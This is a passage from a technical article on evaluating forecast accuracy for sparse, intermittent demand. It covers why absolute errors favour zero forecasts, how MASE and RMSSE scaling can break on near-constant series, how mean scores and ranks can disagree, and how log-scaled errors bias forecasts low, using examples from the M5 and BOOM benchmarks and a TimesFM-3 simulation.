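Morlidge's example, which builds on one from Teunter and Duncan (2009), has five periods with two orders, of 5 and 10 units. Ivan Svetunkov made the same point with simulated data in *Are you sure you're precise?*, a post on his blog Modern Forecasting. Demand in his series occurs in about 40% of periods and averages 30 units when it does. He used the average of the first 100 periods as a forecast for the next 50 and compared it with a forecast of zero.

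| Example | Forecast | MAE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morlidge | Mean (3) | 3.6 | 16 |
| Morlidge | 0 | 3.0 | 25 |
| Svetunkov | Average of past demand | 15.4 | 265 |
| Svetunkov | 0 | 12.4 | 418 |

Morlidge warned that software which selects methods by absolute error can choose poor models and leave companies with the wrong stock. He also noted that most academic comparisons of methods for intermittent demand used absolute errors. Teunter and Duncan had suggested that this might explain why the comparisons disagreed so often.

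To account for this problem, the M5 competition used a measure that approximates the mean of each series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) uses RMSSE for store-level sales for the same reason. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) uses MASE for monthly data from the M3 and M4 competitions but switches to RMSSE for two retail datasets, because MASE would favour all-zero forecasts there.

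Kolassa advises anyone who must report MAE or MASE to report the bias as well. Morlidge combines the two in a "bias-adjusted error", which adds the absolute value of the average error to the average distance of the individual errors from that average. In his example, forecasting the mean gives 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 and forecasting zero gives 3 + 3.6 = 6.6, so the mean is the better forecast by this measure.

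Bias-adjusted absolute error works for constant forecasts, but it isn't consistent for the mean when forecasts vary. Suppose half of all months are quiet and half are busy, and an order for 10 units arrives with probability 0.2 in a quiet month and 0.8 in a busy one. Forecasting the correct means, 2 and 8, gives a bias-adjusted error of 3.2. Forecasting 0 and 10 lowers it to 2, because the under-forecasts in quiet months offset the over-forecasts in busy ones, leaving no overall bias. Squared error is lower for 2 and 8.

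### The TimesFM-3 simulation

A simulation study by Ebrahim and colleagues from October 2026 shows how the choice of metric affects how good TimesFM-3 appears to be. Google Research released this neural network, which has 330 million parameters, in August 2026. Google trained it on more than a trillion data points, and users can apply it to new series without further training.

Published benchmarks may overlap with such training data, so Ebrahim and colleagues simulated new series from nine known processes. They generated 200 series per process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 periods), 7,200 in all, and every method forecast the next 12 periods. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. Its MASE was at most 1.31 times the best method's in any combination, while every classical method in the main comparison had a MASE at least 2.2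 times the best method's in at least one.

One of the nine processes is intermittent demand. An order arrives with probability 0.3 in each period, independently of the past, and averages five units. Mean demand is therefore 1.5 units per period and the median is zero. On this process, TimesFM-3 had a MASE 22% to 27% below that of the best general-purpose classical method, but the best classical methods had a lower RMSSE at every length.

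Ebrahim and colleagues then added an all-zero forecast, benchmarks based on each series' history, and six methods designed for intermittent demand. The table shows the range of average scores over the four lengths. Croston-SBA is Croston's method with a bias correction, and AutoARIMA automatically fits a model that predicts a series from its past values and errors.

| Forecast | RMSSE | MASE | Quantile score | Bias | Periods in stock |
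|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.785–0.825 | 0.668–0.718 | | −0.72 to −0.67 | −91 to −81 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.774–0.806 | 0.683–0.780 | 0.288–0.325 | −0.67 to −0.57 | −81 to −74 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of deciles | 0.694–0.760 | 0.915–1.002 | 0.288–0.325 | −0.06 to −0.01 | −10 to −4 |
| Mean of past demand | 0.692–0.744 | 0.924–0.975 | 0.282–0.314 | −0.07 to −0.02 | −13 to −3 |
| Croston-SBA | 0.694–0.763 | 0.921–1.025 | | −0.04 to 0.05 | −7 to 2 |
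| AutoARIMA | 0.698–0.765 | 0.924–0.996 | 0.341–0.380 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −12 to −3 |

Bias here is the average of forecast minus demand, divided by the naive forecast's training error, so a negative value means the forecasts were too low on average. "Periods in stock" accumulates the errors over time, as a stock level would, and a large negative value implies persistent stock-outs.

The all-zero forecast has the lowest MASE at every length. No method could have a lower expected MASE, because zero is the true median in every period. TimesFM-3 has a nearly equal MASE because its forecasts are close to zero, but its bias and implied stock-outs are almost as severe as those of the all-zero forecast. Four other pre-trained models (TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2 and TiRex) gave similar results.

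TimesFM-3's output contains enough information for a better forecast of the mean than its point forecast. The model returns nine deciles, the 10% to 90% quantiles, and uses the median as its point forecast. When Ebrahim and colleagues averaged the nine deciles instead, the bias almost disappeared and the RMSSE fell to the level of the best intermittent-demand methods. But the MASE rose from at most 0.780 to at least 0.915, so an evaluator looking only at MASE would have rejected the change.

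TimesFM-3 also scored better than AutoARIMA on the quantile score, which is averaged over the nine deciles and scaled like MASE. However, AutoARIMA's quantiles come from normal distributions that put some probability on negative demand. The deciles of past demand, which involve no model, scored slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length.

Ebrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with past demand uses a process that is independent over time, the case that most favours benchmarks based on history. If real demand comes in streaks or seasons, a model might detect them and beat the historical average. Varying the order probability from 0.1 to 0.6, making order sizes more variable and adding outliers did not change the RMSSE result, but those series were also independent over time. The study's real datasets could not test whether streaks or seasons would change the result, because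 they contain almost no intermittent series.

### What MAPE and sMAPE showed in the same simulation

The supplement to the study gives the average MAPE for each process, in percent. Theta and AutoETS are standard statistical methods, and the combination averages their forecasts with AutoARIMA's. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the last cycle, or the last value if the process isn't seasonal.

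| Process | Seasonal naive | Theta | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | Combination | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.68 | 2.34 | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.28 | 2.70 | 2.97 | 2.64 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 9.51 | 9.28 | 9.88 | 10.08 | 9.39 | 9.21 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.36 | 7.47 | 4.99 | 2.86 | 4.54 | 2.80 |
| Trend and seasonality | 2.97 | 3.58 | 3.27 | 2.44 | 2.92 | 2.26 |
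| Sudden jump in level | 2.01 | 2.38 | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.82 |
| Logistic growth | 7.63 | 4.63 | 2.98 | 2.54 | 2.77 | 2.18 |
| Intermittent demand | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.74 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 1.46 |

TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE on seven of the eight processes where MAPE is defined. The comparison excludes the ninth process, where the metrics disagree most.

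Ebrahim and colleagues also point out that, on the seasonal ARIMA process, the seasonal naive forecast ranks first by MAPE, whereas AutoARIMA ranks first by MASE at the three longer lengths. They attribute this difference to MAPE's uneven treatment of high and low forecasts. A simpler explanation is that the MAPE figures are averages over all four lengths, including the shortest, where AutoARIMA did badly. Averaging MASE the same way gives the same order as MAPE: seasonal naive (1.03), TimesFM-3 (1.23), AutoARIMA (1.27).

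On intermittent demand, sMAPE reverses the MASE ranking. TimesFM-3 has the worst sMAPE of the six methods, at 192% to 199%, and the seasonal naive forecast has the best, at 84% to 87%. The naive forecast repeats the last value, which is exactly zero about 70% of the time, whereas a tiny positive forecast gets the maximum penalty in every month without demand. By the same calculation, always forecasting exactly zero should score about 60%.

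### Models that report a median by default

A user who asks TimesFM-3 for "the forecast" gets a median but can't tell that from the number alone. The same can happen with any model trained to minimize absolute error. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 training objectives on more than 60,000 retail series and found that models trained on absolute error under-forecast sparse demand, while models trained on squared error over-forecast it. They argue that these biases can persist even when a model captures every temporal pattern, because the training objective determines which number the model learns to output.

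A benchmark can therefore mix medians from some models with means from others. On intermittent series, the medians will score better on MASE and the means on RMSSE, regardless of which models have the better predictive distributions. The evaluator should find out whether each model reports a median or a mean and, where possible, extract the one that matches the metric. If this isn't documented, the evaluator can check by comparing the total of the forecasts with total demand over a long test, since medians of sparse demand will add up to far too little.

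Averaging deciles is a convenient way to approximate the mean, but it is unreliable for heavy tails. In the running example, the correct deciles are six zeros followed by 5.1, 10 and 19.6. Their average is 3.9, which is 41% below the true mean of 6.6, because none of the nine deciles reflects how large the top tenth of outcomes can be. Even in the TimesFM-3 simulation, the exact deciles of the demand process average only 1.1, while its mean is 1.5. The near-zero bias in the table must therefore be partly due to errors in the model's deciles. Using a model that can output its mean directly, or draw many samples from its predictive distribution, is more reliable.

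### When zero is the right answer

One can object that none of this is a fault in MAE. The software company Blue Yonder argues in *How to fix mean absolute error* that the evaluator may choose the metric, but the metric determines which summary of the distribution is the correct forecast. On this view, zero is the correct forecast under MAE when most outcomes are zero. Svetunkov likewise accepts MAE for anyone who wants the median.

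The objection is right, and some decisions should use the median. Suppose a bakery loses as much on each unsold cake as on each missed sale. If a particular cake gets no orders on more than half of days, the bakery should not bake it in advance, even if the occasional order is large.

Most stock decisions have less balanced costs. If a share q of outcomes are zero, holding a first unit pays off when a missing unit costs more than q/(1 − q) times as much as a surplus one. This threshold is 1.5 in the running example and 9 for a part with 90% zeros. An airline that would have to ground an aircraft for lack of a part may well have a cost ratio above the threshold, and would then need a high quantile instead of the median.

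The defence also does little to help an evaluator who wants to know which method models the data best. If the probability of demand never exceeds one half, the best possible model gets the same MAE as forecasting zero every time, which anyone can do without looking at the data.

### Adding up demand over longer periods

Zeros often appear because a company records demand in short periods. Kolassa (2016) observes in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting* that growing computing power lets companies store data in finer detail, which produces series with lower counts. Adding up demand over longer periods can move the median away from zero.

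Take a year with three orders:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Third quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth quarter | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Demand is zero in nine of the twelve months. Forecasting zero every month gives an MAE of 2.25, and forecasting the monthly mean of 2.25 gives 3.38. But demand is zero in only one of the four quarters. For quarterly totals, forecasting zero gives an MAE of 6.75, and forecasting the mean of 6.75 gives 3.75. Switching to quarterly totals reverses the ranking, although the forecasts and the demand are the same.

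If periods are independent, the probability of no demand over k periods is q^k, and the median stops being zero once this falls below one half:

| Share of zeros in single periods | Periods to add together | Share of zeros in the totals |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 36% |
| 70% | 2 | 49% |
| 80% | 4 | 41% |
| 90% | 7 | 48% |
| 95% | 14 | 49% |

Demand for a typical Royal Air Force part, which is zero in 90% of months, would therefore need to be totaled over seven months. If demand comes in streaks, the runs of zeros last longer, and the totals may need to cover more periods than the table shows.

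Even when the median of the totals is positive, it can be well below the mean. In the running example, two-month totals have a median of 5.6 and a mean of 13.2, and quarterly totals have a median of about 11 and a mean of 19.8. MAE on quarterly totals is therefore still lowest for forecasts more than 40% below average demand. An evaluator who wants forecasts of the mean should keep using squared error or one of the deviances, even after adding periods together.

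A method can forecast from unaggregated data and still be scored on aggregated outcomes. Chin and colleagues scored 38 methods on total demand over six months, the time it takes to replenish a part. For 70% to 88% of the parts, smoothing the original monthly data was more accurate than aggregating the data before forecasting. Even on six-month totals, the methods with the lowest absolute errors tended to forecast about the right amount or too little.

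The length of the totals should depend on the decision the forecast supports. If a replacement part takes six months to arrive, the planner needs to know demand over those six months, and the timing of orders within them matters less. If the planner can restock every week, a six-month total hides timing errors that could leave the shelf empty. Longer totals also leave fewer observations to test on, since two years of data contain 24 months but only four separate six-month periods.

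## Scaling and combining errors across many series

To compare forecasting methods across thousands of spare parts using one number per method, a company has to put the errors of different series on a common scale and then combine them. The scaling method and the combining method can each change which forecasting method ranks best.

### Why errors need a common scale

Suppose a warehouse stocks bolts and engines. Method A misses monthly demand by 200 bolts and 2 engines on average, and method B by 196 bolts and 4 engines. The average MAE is 101 for method A and 100 for method B. Method B ranks first because its bolt errors are 2% smaller, although its engine errors are twice as large. If the naive forecast misses by 250 bolts and 2.5 engines, method A has a MASE of 0.8 on both series, while method B has 0.78 on bolts and 1.6 on engines. Method A then has the lower average, 0.8 against 1.19.

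Scaling is unnecessary when the errors already share a unit that matters to the user. If a warehouse manager knows what each missing or surplus item costs, they can add up the costs.

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler called MASE "the best available measure of forecast accuracy" and proposed scaled errors as the standard. They tried many measures on three ordinary series, and only MASE gave finite values on all three. They rejected two other ways of removing the scale. Dividing each error by the naive forecast's error in the same period fails when that error is zero, and the ratios have infinite variance. Dividing one method's MAE by another's requires several forecasts of the same series.

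### When the denominator is zero or tiny

MASE and RMSSE divide by the naive forecast's error on the training data. If the history is constant, that error is zero and both metrics are infinite or undefined. Makridakis and colleagues, who organized the M5 competition, describe this as the only case in which RMSSE has no finite value. Constant histories are rare in most data but not among slow-moving parts. If a part has a 10% chance of demand each month, independently, the chance of no demand at all is 8% over two years and 0.2% over five. In a collection of 5,000 such parts, about nine would still have a denominator of zero after five years.

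A nearly constant history can do more damage, because the software returns a number and raises no error. Suppose a part had a single order for one unit in five years. The naive forecast missed by one unit twice in 59 months, so the denominator of MASE is 2/59 = 0.034. In the test year, a customer places one order for 20 units. The MASE is 49 for a forecast of zero and 61 for a forecast of 0.5 units a month. If 49 other parts have a MASE of about 0.8, this part alone raises the average to 1.8. It also favours the zero forecast by 12 points, so the competing method would have to score 0.25 lower on average across the other parts to reverse the result. RMSSE reduces the problem, but the zero forecast still scores 31.

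Sparse series also get extra influence when the history is long enough to measure the denominator well. If an order for s units arrives with probability p in each period, the naive forecast's long-run average absolute error is 2p(1 − p)s. For one-unit orders, this is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.095 when p is 5%. Forecasting one unit too many in a period therefore adds 2 to the scaled error when p is 50% and 10.5 when p is 5%.

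Short histories also make the denominator noisy. In the TimesFM-3 simulation, Ebrahim and colleagues found that for one seasonal process, the denominator's standard deviation across simulated series was 33% of its mean with 24 months of data and 9% with 200. The figures for the running example are higher, about 53% and 18%, because its demand is so uneven. Two identical parts with two years of history can easily have denominators that differ by a factor of two. This doesn't affect the ratio of two methods' scores on the same part, since both methods share the denominator, but it makes the part's weight in the average depend partly on chance.

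One series can severely distort an average MASE. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasting methods on data published after the release of every pre-trained model it tested. Its electricity group initially contained 47 series. One of them, hydroelectric generation in a part of Denmark that has none, was nearly constant. On this series, two neural models had errors so large relative to the MASE denominator that their mean MASE for the whole group was on the order of a million. Without it, the group means of all 13 methods lay between 1.05 and 1.44.

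Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the series under a rule that excludes any series with fewer than three distinct values in its input window. The rule suits electricity and weather data, but it would also exclude the series for a spare part that customers only ever order one at a time, because that history contains only zeros and ones. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a different screen for TIME, a benchmark of 50 datasets. They flag a series as nearly constant if its five most frequent values make up most of the observations or if its values vary too little by a measure of entropy. The first test would flag the running example, since zero alone accounts for 60% of its months. A person then reviews each flagged series in context and decides whether to keep it, so a genuine intermittent series may stay.

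Zhang and colleagues leave MASE undefined when the denominator is zero. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) instead adds a small positive constant to the denominator. This always gives a number, but the number may not be useful. For example, with a constant of 0.00000001, an average error of 0.01 on a flat series gives a MASE of one million. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) checked that none of the 100 forecasting tasks in the *fev-bench* benchmark had a denominator close to zero.

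### Choosing a scaling factor

*Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) compares the naive error with two other denominators. One is the in-sample mean, the average of the training data. The other is the in-sample score of the empirical distribution. To calculate it, the evaluator treats the training values as a predictive distribution and scores that distribution on the same values, using the same metric that will evaluate the forecasting methods.

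The table gives the long-run value of each factor in the running example. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of a whole predictive distribution by averaging quantile scores over all quantile levels.

| Scaling factor | Running example | Zero when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast's absolute error | 10.7 | All past values are equal | Can give the sparsest series too much influence |
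| In-sample mean | 6.6 | All past values are zero | Unsuitable when only some series have trends |
| In-sample score of the empirical distribution | 5.3 for CRPS, 3.5 for the 90% quantile score | All past values are equal | Must be recalculated for each metric |

None of the three scaling factors works for a part with no past demand. Only the in-sample mean works when the history is constant and positive, but it makes no sense for data that can be negative, such as temperatures in Celsius, because their mean can happen to be close to zero.

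The choice of scaling factor may not matter much. When periods are independent, the expected CRPS of the true distribution is exactly half the expected error of the naive forecast, which is why the table shows 5.3 and 10.7. With long histories, the two factors then give every series the same relative weight. On their three inventory datasets, Corani and colleagues found that the choice among the three factors never changed which of two models had the lower average score. They still recommend checking any conclusion with at least two factors.

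### The M5 competition's weighted RMSSE

The M5 competition asked for 28 days of forecasts for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. It scored them with a weighted average of RMSSE:

WRMSSE = Σ wᵢ · RMSSEᵢ

The sum runs over 42,840 series at twelve levels of detail. The most detailed level has 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and the least detailed has a single series for total sales. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the series' dollar sales in the last 28 days of the training data.

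Makridakis and colleagues chose squared errors because they wanted forecasts of average sales. Many products went on sale after the data began, so they calculated each product's denominator only from its first sale onwards. Otherwise, a long run of zeros before the launch would have made the denominator too small. They used dollar weights because errors on high-revenue products matter more to a retailer.

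The dollar weights also limit the effect of tiny denominators. A product that sold nothing in the last 28 days of training has a weight of zero, so its RMSSE doesn't count at the most detailed level, however large it is. The drawback is that a popular product that was out of stock for those four weeks doesn't count at that level either.

Squared errors also suit the competition's structure. Entrants forecast only the most detailed series, and the organizers added up those forecasts to get the rest. As *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* points out, only means generally add up in this way.

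Dollar sales add up to the same total at every level, so each of the twelve levels has one twelfth of the weight. Makridakis and colleagues saw no reason to favour any level, because the competition did not focus on a particular decision. The nine levels that combine whole departments or more contain only 154 series but have 75% of the weight. The most detailed level contains the 30,490 series with the most zeros and has 8%. A good WRMSSE is therefore weak evidence that a method handles sparse demand well, and a planner who restocks individual shelves should check accuracy at the most detailed level separately.

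Averaging RMSSE across series also makes it favour forecasts of the mean less strongly. RMSSE takes a square root for each series before averaging, which reduces the influence of the large errors that make squared error favour the mean. With a single test period, RMSSE is a scaled absolute error, so its average across many similar series is lowest for forecasts of the median. With more test periods, the best forecast moves towards the mean, but slowly when demand is sparse.

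Consider a large number of parts with an order for one unit in 10% of months. Mean demand is 0.1 and the denominator is the same for all parts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The table shows the expected results for two constant forecasts:

| Months tested | Average squared error, forecast 0 | Average squared error, forecast 0.1 | Average RMSE, forecast 0 | Average RMSE, forecast 0.1 | Parts on which 0 scores better |
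|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.213 | 0.249 | 53% |
| 12 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.260 | 0.272 | 28% |
| 24 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 29% |

With a one-year test, always forecasting zero gives a lower average RMSE than forecasting the true mean of 0.1. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging the squared scaled errors across parts and then taking the root once. The effect was probably milder in M5, where most daily series have several sales during the 28-day test.

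### Five ways to combine scores

Suppose an evaluator divides each method's error on five series by a benchmark method's error. Method A has a ratio of 0.9 on four series and 1.5 on the fifth. Method B has a ratio of 1 on all five. The last column shows method A's results if a faulty denominator turns the 1.5 into 1,500.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Method A with the faulty value |
|---|---|---|---|
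| Arithmetic mean | 1.02 | 1.00 | 301 |
| Geometric mean | 0.997 | 1.00 | 3.97 |
| Median | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean rank | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Win rate | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Lower is better for every summary except the win rate. Method B does better on the arithmetic mean, and method A does better on everything else. The faulty value has no effect on the median, mean rank or win rate, but neither would a real, very large forecast error on the fifth series.

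The geometric mean multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result. Benchmark designers prefer it for ratios because the arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. If method A has half the error of method B on one series and twice the error on another, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 whichever method is the denominator, so each method looks 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 either way, and changing the benchmark method never changes its ranking of the methods.

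A method's mean rank is its average position across the series, where 1 is the lowest error. Its win rate is the share of comparisons with other methods that it wins. Hyndman and Koehler left ranks out of their study because ranks depend on how many methods take part and don't reflect the size of the errors. Shchur and colleagues note the same limits for the win rate, so they also report a "skill score", which is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios to a seasonal naive forecast. They restrict each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so a perfect forecast on one of their 100 tasks lowers the geometric mean by at most about 5% compared with a ratio of 1, rather than reducing it to zero.

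*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also combines several summaries, with the geometric mean of MASE ratios as its main result and the average rank as its second. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) adds "improvability", the average gap between a model's error and that of the best model on each task. The Chronos-2 model has an improvability of 4.5% by MASE on the fev-bench tasks, compared with 10.5% for the next best model. Unlike a win rate, improvability reflects the size of the errors, but it still changes when someone adds a better model to the comparison.

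### How BOOM handles constant stretches

BOOM, the server-monitoring benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, has to cope with series that stay constant for long stretches. A model can forecast such a stretch perfectly, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other results. BOOM therefore uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a small constant ε to each score before taking logarithms. The usual definition is

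exp( (1/n) Σ log(mᵢ + ε) ) − ε

where mᵢ is the score on series i. BOOM sets ε to 0.00001. Its published formula adds ε at the end instead of subtracting it, which changes the result by only 0.00002.

The size of ε determines how much a perfect forecast is worth. Suppose model P has zero error on one of ten series and matches the benchmark method on the other nine, while model Q halves the benchmark's error on all ten:

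| ε | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When ε is set to BOOM's constant, model P wins because of one flat series that may have been trivial to forecast, but model Q wins when ε is 0.01. In a small comparison, the evaluator's choice of ε can change which model wins.

The constant matters much less in BOOM itself, which has about 7,400 evaluations, so each additional score of zero lowers a model's overall score by only roughly 0.15%. Toto, the model that Datadog released with the benchmark, had a MASE 13% below that of the next best model. To gain that lead from zeros alone, Toto would have needed about 90 more of them than the next best model, and Cohen and colleagues mention only a handful.

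Some CRPS values in BOOM are invalid because the calculation divides by zero. Cohen and colleagues replace these with the model's average CRPS on the remaining series. This keeps the benchmark usable, but it assumes the model did about as well on the problem series as on the others, so a terrible forecast on a problem series doesn't worsen the model's score.

Cohen and colleagues put the flattest series in a separate subset. They group related series into queries, with a median of 60 series per query, and move a whole query to this subset if any of its series has a naive error of zero in the training or test data. A single flat test window is therefore enough to move the query. They score the subset with unscaled MAE and CRPS and take arithmetic means, which avoids dividing by a naive error.

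This subset is worth keeping because its results show a weakness in Toto, the model with the best CRPS on the main benchmark. The point forecasts were easy, and all the pre-trained models had an MAE of 0.014 or less. But Toto's CRPS was the second worst, at 0.025 compared with 0.003 for the best model. Cohen and colleagues found that its prediction intervals were too wide on at least some flat series.

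One of BOOM's filters removes series that were constant throughout the history and then changed scale abruptly in the test period, on the grounds that nobody could forecast them meaningfully. This is reasonable for comparing models, but operators most want to anticipate events like the first burst of failed requests after months with none. A good score on BOOM doesn't show whether a model can forecast such events.

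### Mean scores or mean ranks?

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi make ranks their primary comparison. In the electricity group, removing the Danish series didn't change the conclusion from the ranks, but it changed the mean by six orders of magnitude. On their final data, the same method had the best mean MASE and the best mean rank in four of the seven groups. In the other three, the two winners' mean MASEs differed by less than 2%, so the disagreements had little practical importance.

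Corani and colleagues argue for the mean scaled score. In a simulation, they drew outcomes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and compared two forecasts. One was the true distribution, and the other was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.85. They repeated this for 100,000 test sets at each of three lengths, treating every test set as a separate series. Bold marks the cases in which the wrong forecast won:

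| Metric | Outcomes per test | Mean score, true | Mean score, too narrow | Mean rank, true | Mean rank, too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 4 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| CRPS | 28 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| CRPS | 100 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 1.84 |
| 90% quantile score | 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.59 | **1.41** |
| 90% quantile score | 28 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| 90% quantile score | 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 1.71 |
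| 99% quantile score | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.91 | **1.09** |
| 99% quantile score | 28 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.58 | **1.42** |
| 99% quantile score | 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.37 | 1.63 |

The true distribution had the best mean score in all nine cases but the best mean rank in only six, even with 100,000 series.

The 99% quantile shows why. Its true value is 2.33, but the narrow forecast is 1.98. If no outcome in a test exceeds 1.98, the narrow forecast scores better because it is closer to all of them. This happens in 91% of tests with four outcomes, 51% of tests with 28 and 9% of tests with 100. In the remaining tests the narrow forecast can score much worse, because the 99% quantile score weights each unit of under-forecast 99 times as heavily as each unit of over-forecast. Ranks omit the size of this difference. Only longer tests help; adding more series doesn't, because each new series is just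 as likely to lack a large outcome.

The mean score estimates the average difference between two models, while the mean rank depends on how often that difference is positive. The two can favour different models when the differences are skewed. The median score and the geometric mean of ratios can mislead for similar reasons. In the same simulation, both favoured the narrow forecast for the 90% and 99% quantiles with four outcomes per test. The geometric mean also slightly favoured it for CRPS, with a ratio of 0.995.

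Corani and colleagues then compared two models of real demand, the Poisson and the negative binomial. The negative binomial is a count distribution whose variance can exceed its mean, so it allows for larger spikes in demand. On the 30,490 most detailed M5 series, they varied the test length from 1 to 28 days:

| Metric | Choice by mean scaled score | Choice by mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Negative binomial | Negative binomial |
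| 75% and 83.5% quantile scores | Poisson | Poisson |
| 97.5% quantile score | Negative binomial | Poisson in short tests, negative binomial in long ones |
| 99.5% quantile score | Negative binomial | Poisson at every length |

Nobody knows the true distribution of Walmart's sales, so the results at the two high quantiles can't prove which summary is right. Corani and colleagues treat the negative binomial as the correct choice because earlier research favours it for intermittent demand and its mean rank improves steadily as the test gets longer. At the 97.5% level, the ranks eventually came to favour it. Its mean rank also improved for car parts with six test months and Royal Air Force parts with twelve, although the ranks still didn't favour it by the end of those tests. This evidence is persuasive for high quantiles, which planners use to set stock levels.

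When most outcomes are zero, the problem also affects forecasts of the mean. In the earlier table of parts with one order every ten months, 53% of parts have no orders during a six-month test, so forecasting zero beats forecasting the true mean on those parts. Zero therefore gets the better mean rank, even though the true mean has a 10% lower average squared error.

The evidence for and against ranks concerns different failures. The Danish data, which mostly have few zeros, show that a faulty denominator can ruin a mean of MASE values. The simulation and the inventory data show that ranks can hide rare but serious errors. However, the simulation needed no scaling, and the inventory results don't show how a mean behaves with a denominator close to zero. Ranks are a poor remedy for bad denominators on heavy-tailed series because they also discard the large errors that distinguish a good forecast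 from a bad one.

To guard against both failures, an evaluator can set a rule, before looking at any results, for which scaling factors are zero or too small to be meaningful in the units of the data. The evaluator can then report the series with those factors separately, using unscaled errors. For the rest, the main result can be the arithmetic mean of the scaled scores, calculated with each of two scaling factors and with tests as long as the data allow. The evaluator can then calculate the mean ranks as a check.

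If the mean and the ranks disagree, it helps to list the series that contribute most to the difference in means. A single series with a tiny denominator points to a scaling fault that the rule missed. If the difference comes from spikes in demand that one method under-forecast, the mean is more reliable than the ranks, though a result based on only two or three spikes is still uncertain.

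## Scoring logarithms and changes instead of raw values

Dividing by a scaling factor makes series comparable but leaves the extremes within each series as large as before. Taking logarithms of the outcomes and forecasts before scoring them shrinks the extremes as well. The usual metric of this kind is the root mean squared logarithmic error:

RMSLE = √( (1/n) Σ (log(1 + yₜ) − log(1 + fₜ))² )

We add 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. An outcome of 0 then stays 0, an outcome of 10 becomes 2.4 and an outcome of 1,000 becomes 6.9.

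The difference between two logarithms is roughly a relative error. With natural logarithms, a forecast of half the outcome gives an error of about 0.69, whether the outcome is 100 or 100,000. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) compared the absolute error of logarithms with several percentage errors and found it closest to the symmetric percentage error, even when the forecast and outcome differ by a factor of two or three.

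Taking logarithms greatly reduces the influence of extreme values. In the earlier sample of 99 outcomes of 10 and one of 1,000, a forecast of 20 beat a forecast of 10 on squared error. On squared log error, the forecast of 10 does better, with a total of 20 against 56, and the large outcome would have to exceed a quadrillion for the forecast of 20 to win. In general, if the probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), the probability that the logarithm exceeds z falls as e^(−αz), which is fast enough for every moment of the logarithm to be finite. The expected squared log error of a fixed forecast is therefore finite for any tail exponent, even when the outcome has no finite mean.

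### The best forecast falls far below the mean

Scoring logarithms reduces the influence of extreme values, but it favors forecasts below the mean. For the spare part in the running example, the best forecast under squared log error is 1.66, while the mean is 6.6. A planner who adds up twelve such forecasts plans for 20 units a year, but the part needs 79 on average. Training a model on log(1 + y) with squared errors and then converting its output back to units causes the same underestimate.

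When the outcome is uncertain, RMSLE favors a forecast below the mean, because the logarithm shrinks the large outcomes that pull the mean up. This can be surprising, because for any given outcome RMSLE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, the log error is 0.68 for a forecast of 50 and 0.40 for a forecast of 150.

Scoring logarithms gives more weight to errors on small numbers and less to errors on large ones. With log(x + 1), forecasting 1 when the outcome is 0 gives an absolute error of log 2, the same as forecasting 500 when the outcome is 1,001.

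### The added constant is a hidden unit

Like a constant added to the denominator of a percentage error, the 1 makes the score depend on the recording unit. Here the unit also changes the best forecast, which the table converts back to single units:

| Constant added, in single units | Same as adding 1 to data recorded in | Best forecast in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Tenths of a unit | 0.54 |
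| 1 | Single units | 1.66 |
| 10 | Tens | 3.8 |
| 100 | Hundreds | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | Thousands | 6.5 |

If the constant a is very large, log(y + a) is almost a straight line over the range of the data, so the best forecast approaches the mean and taking the logarithm has little effect.

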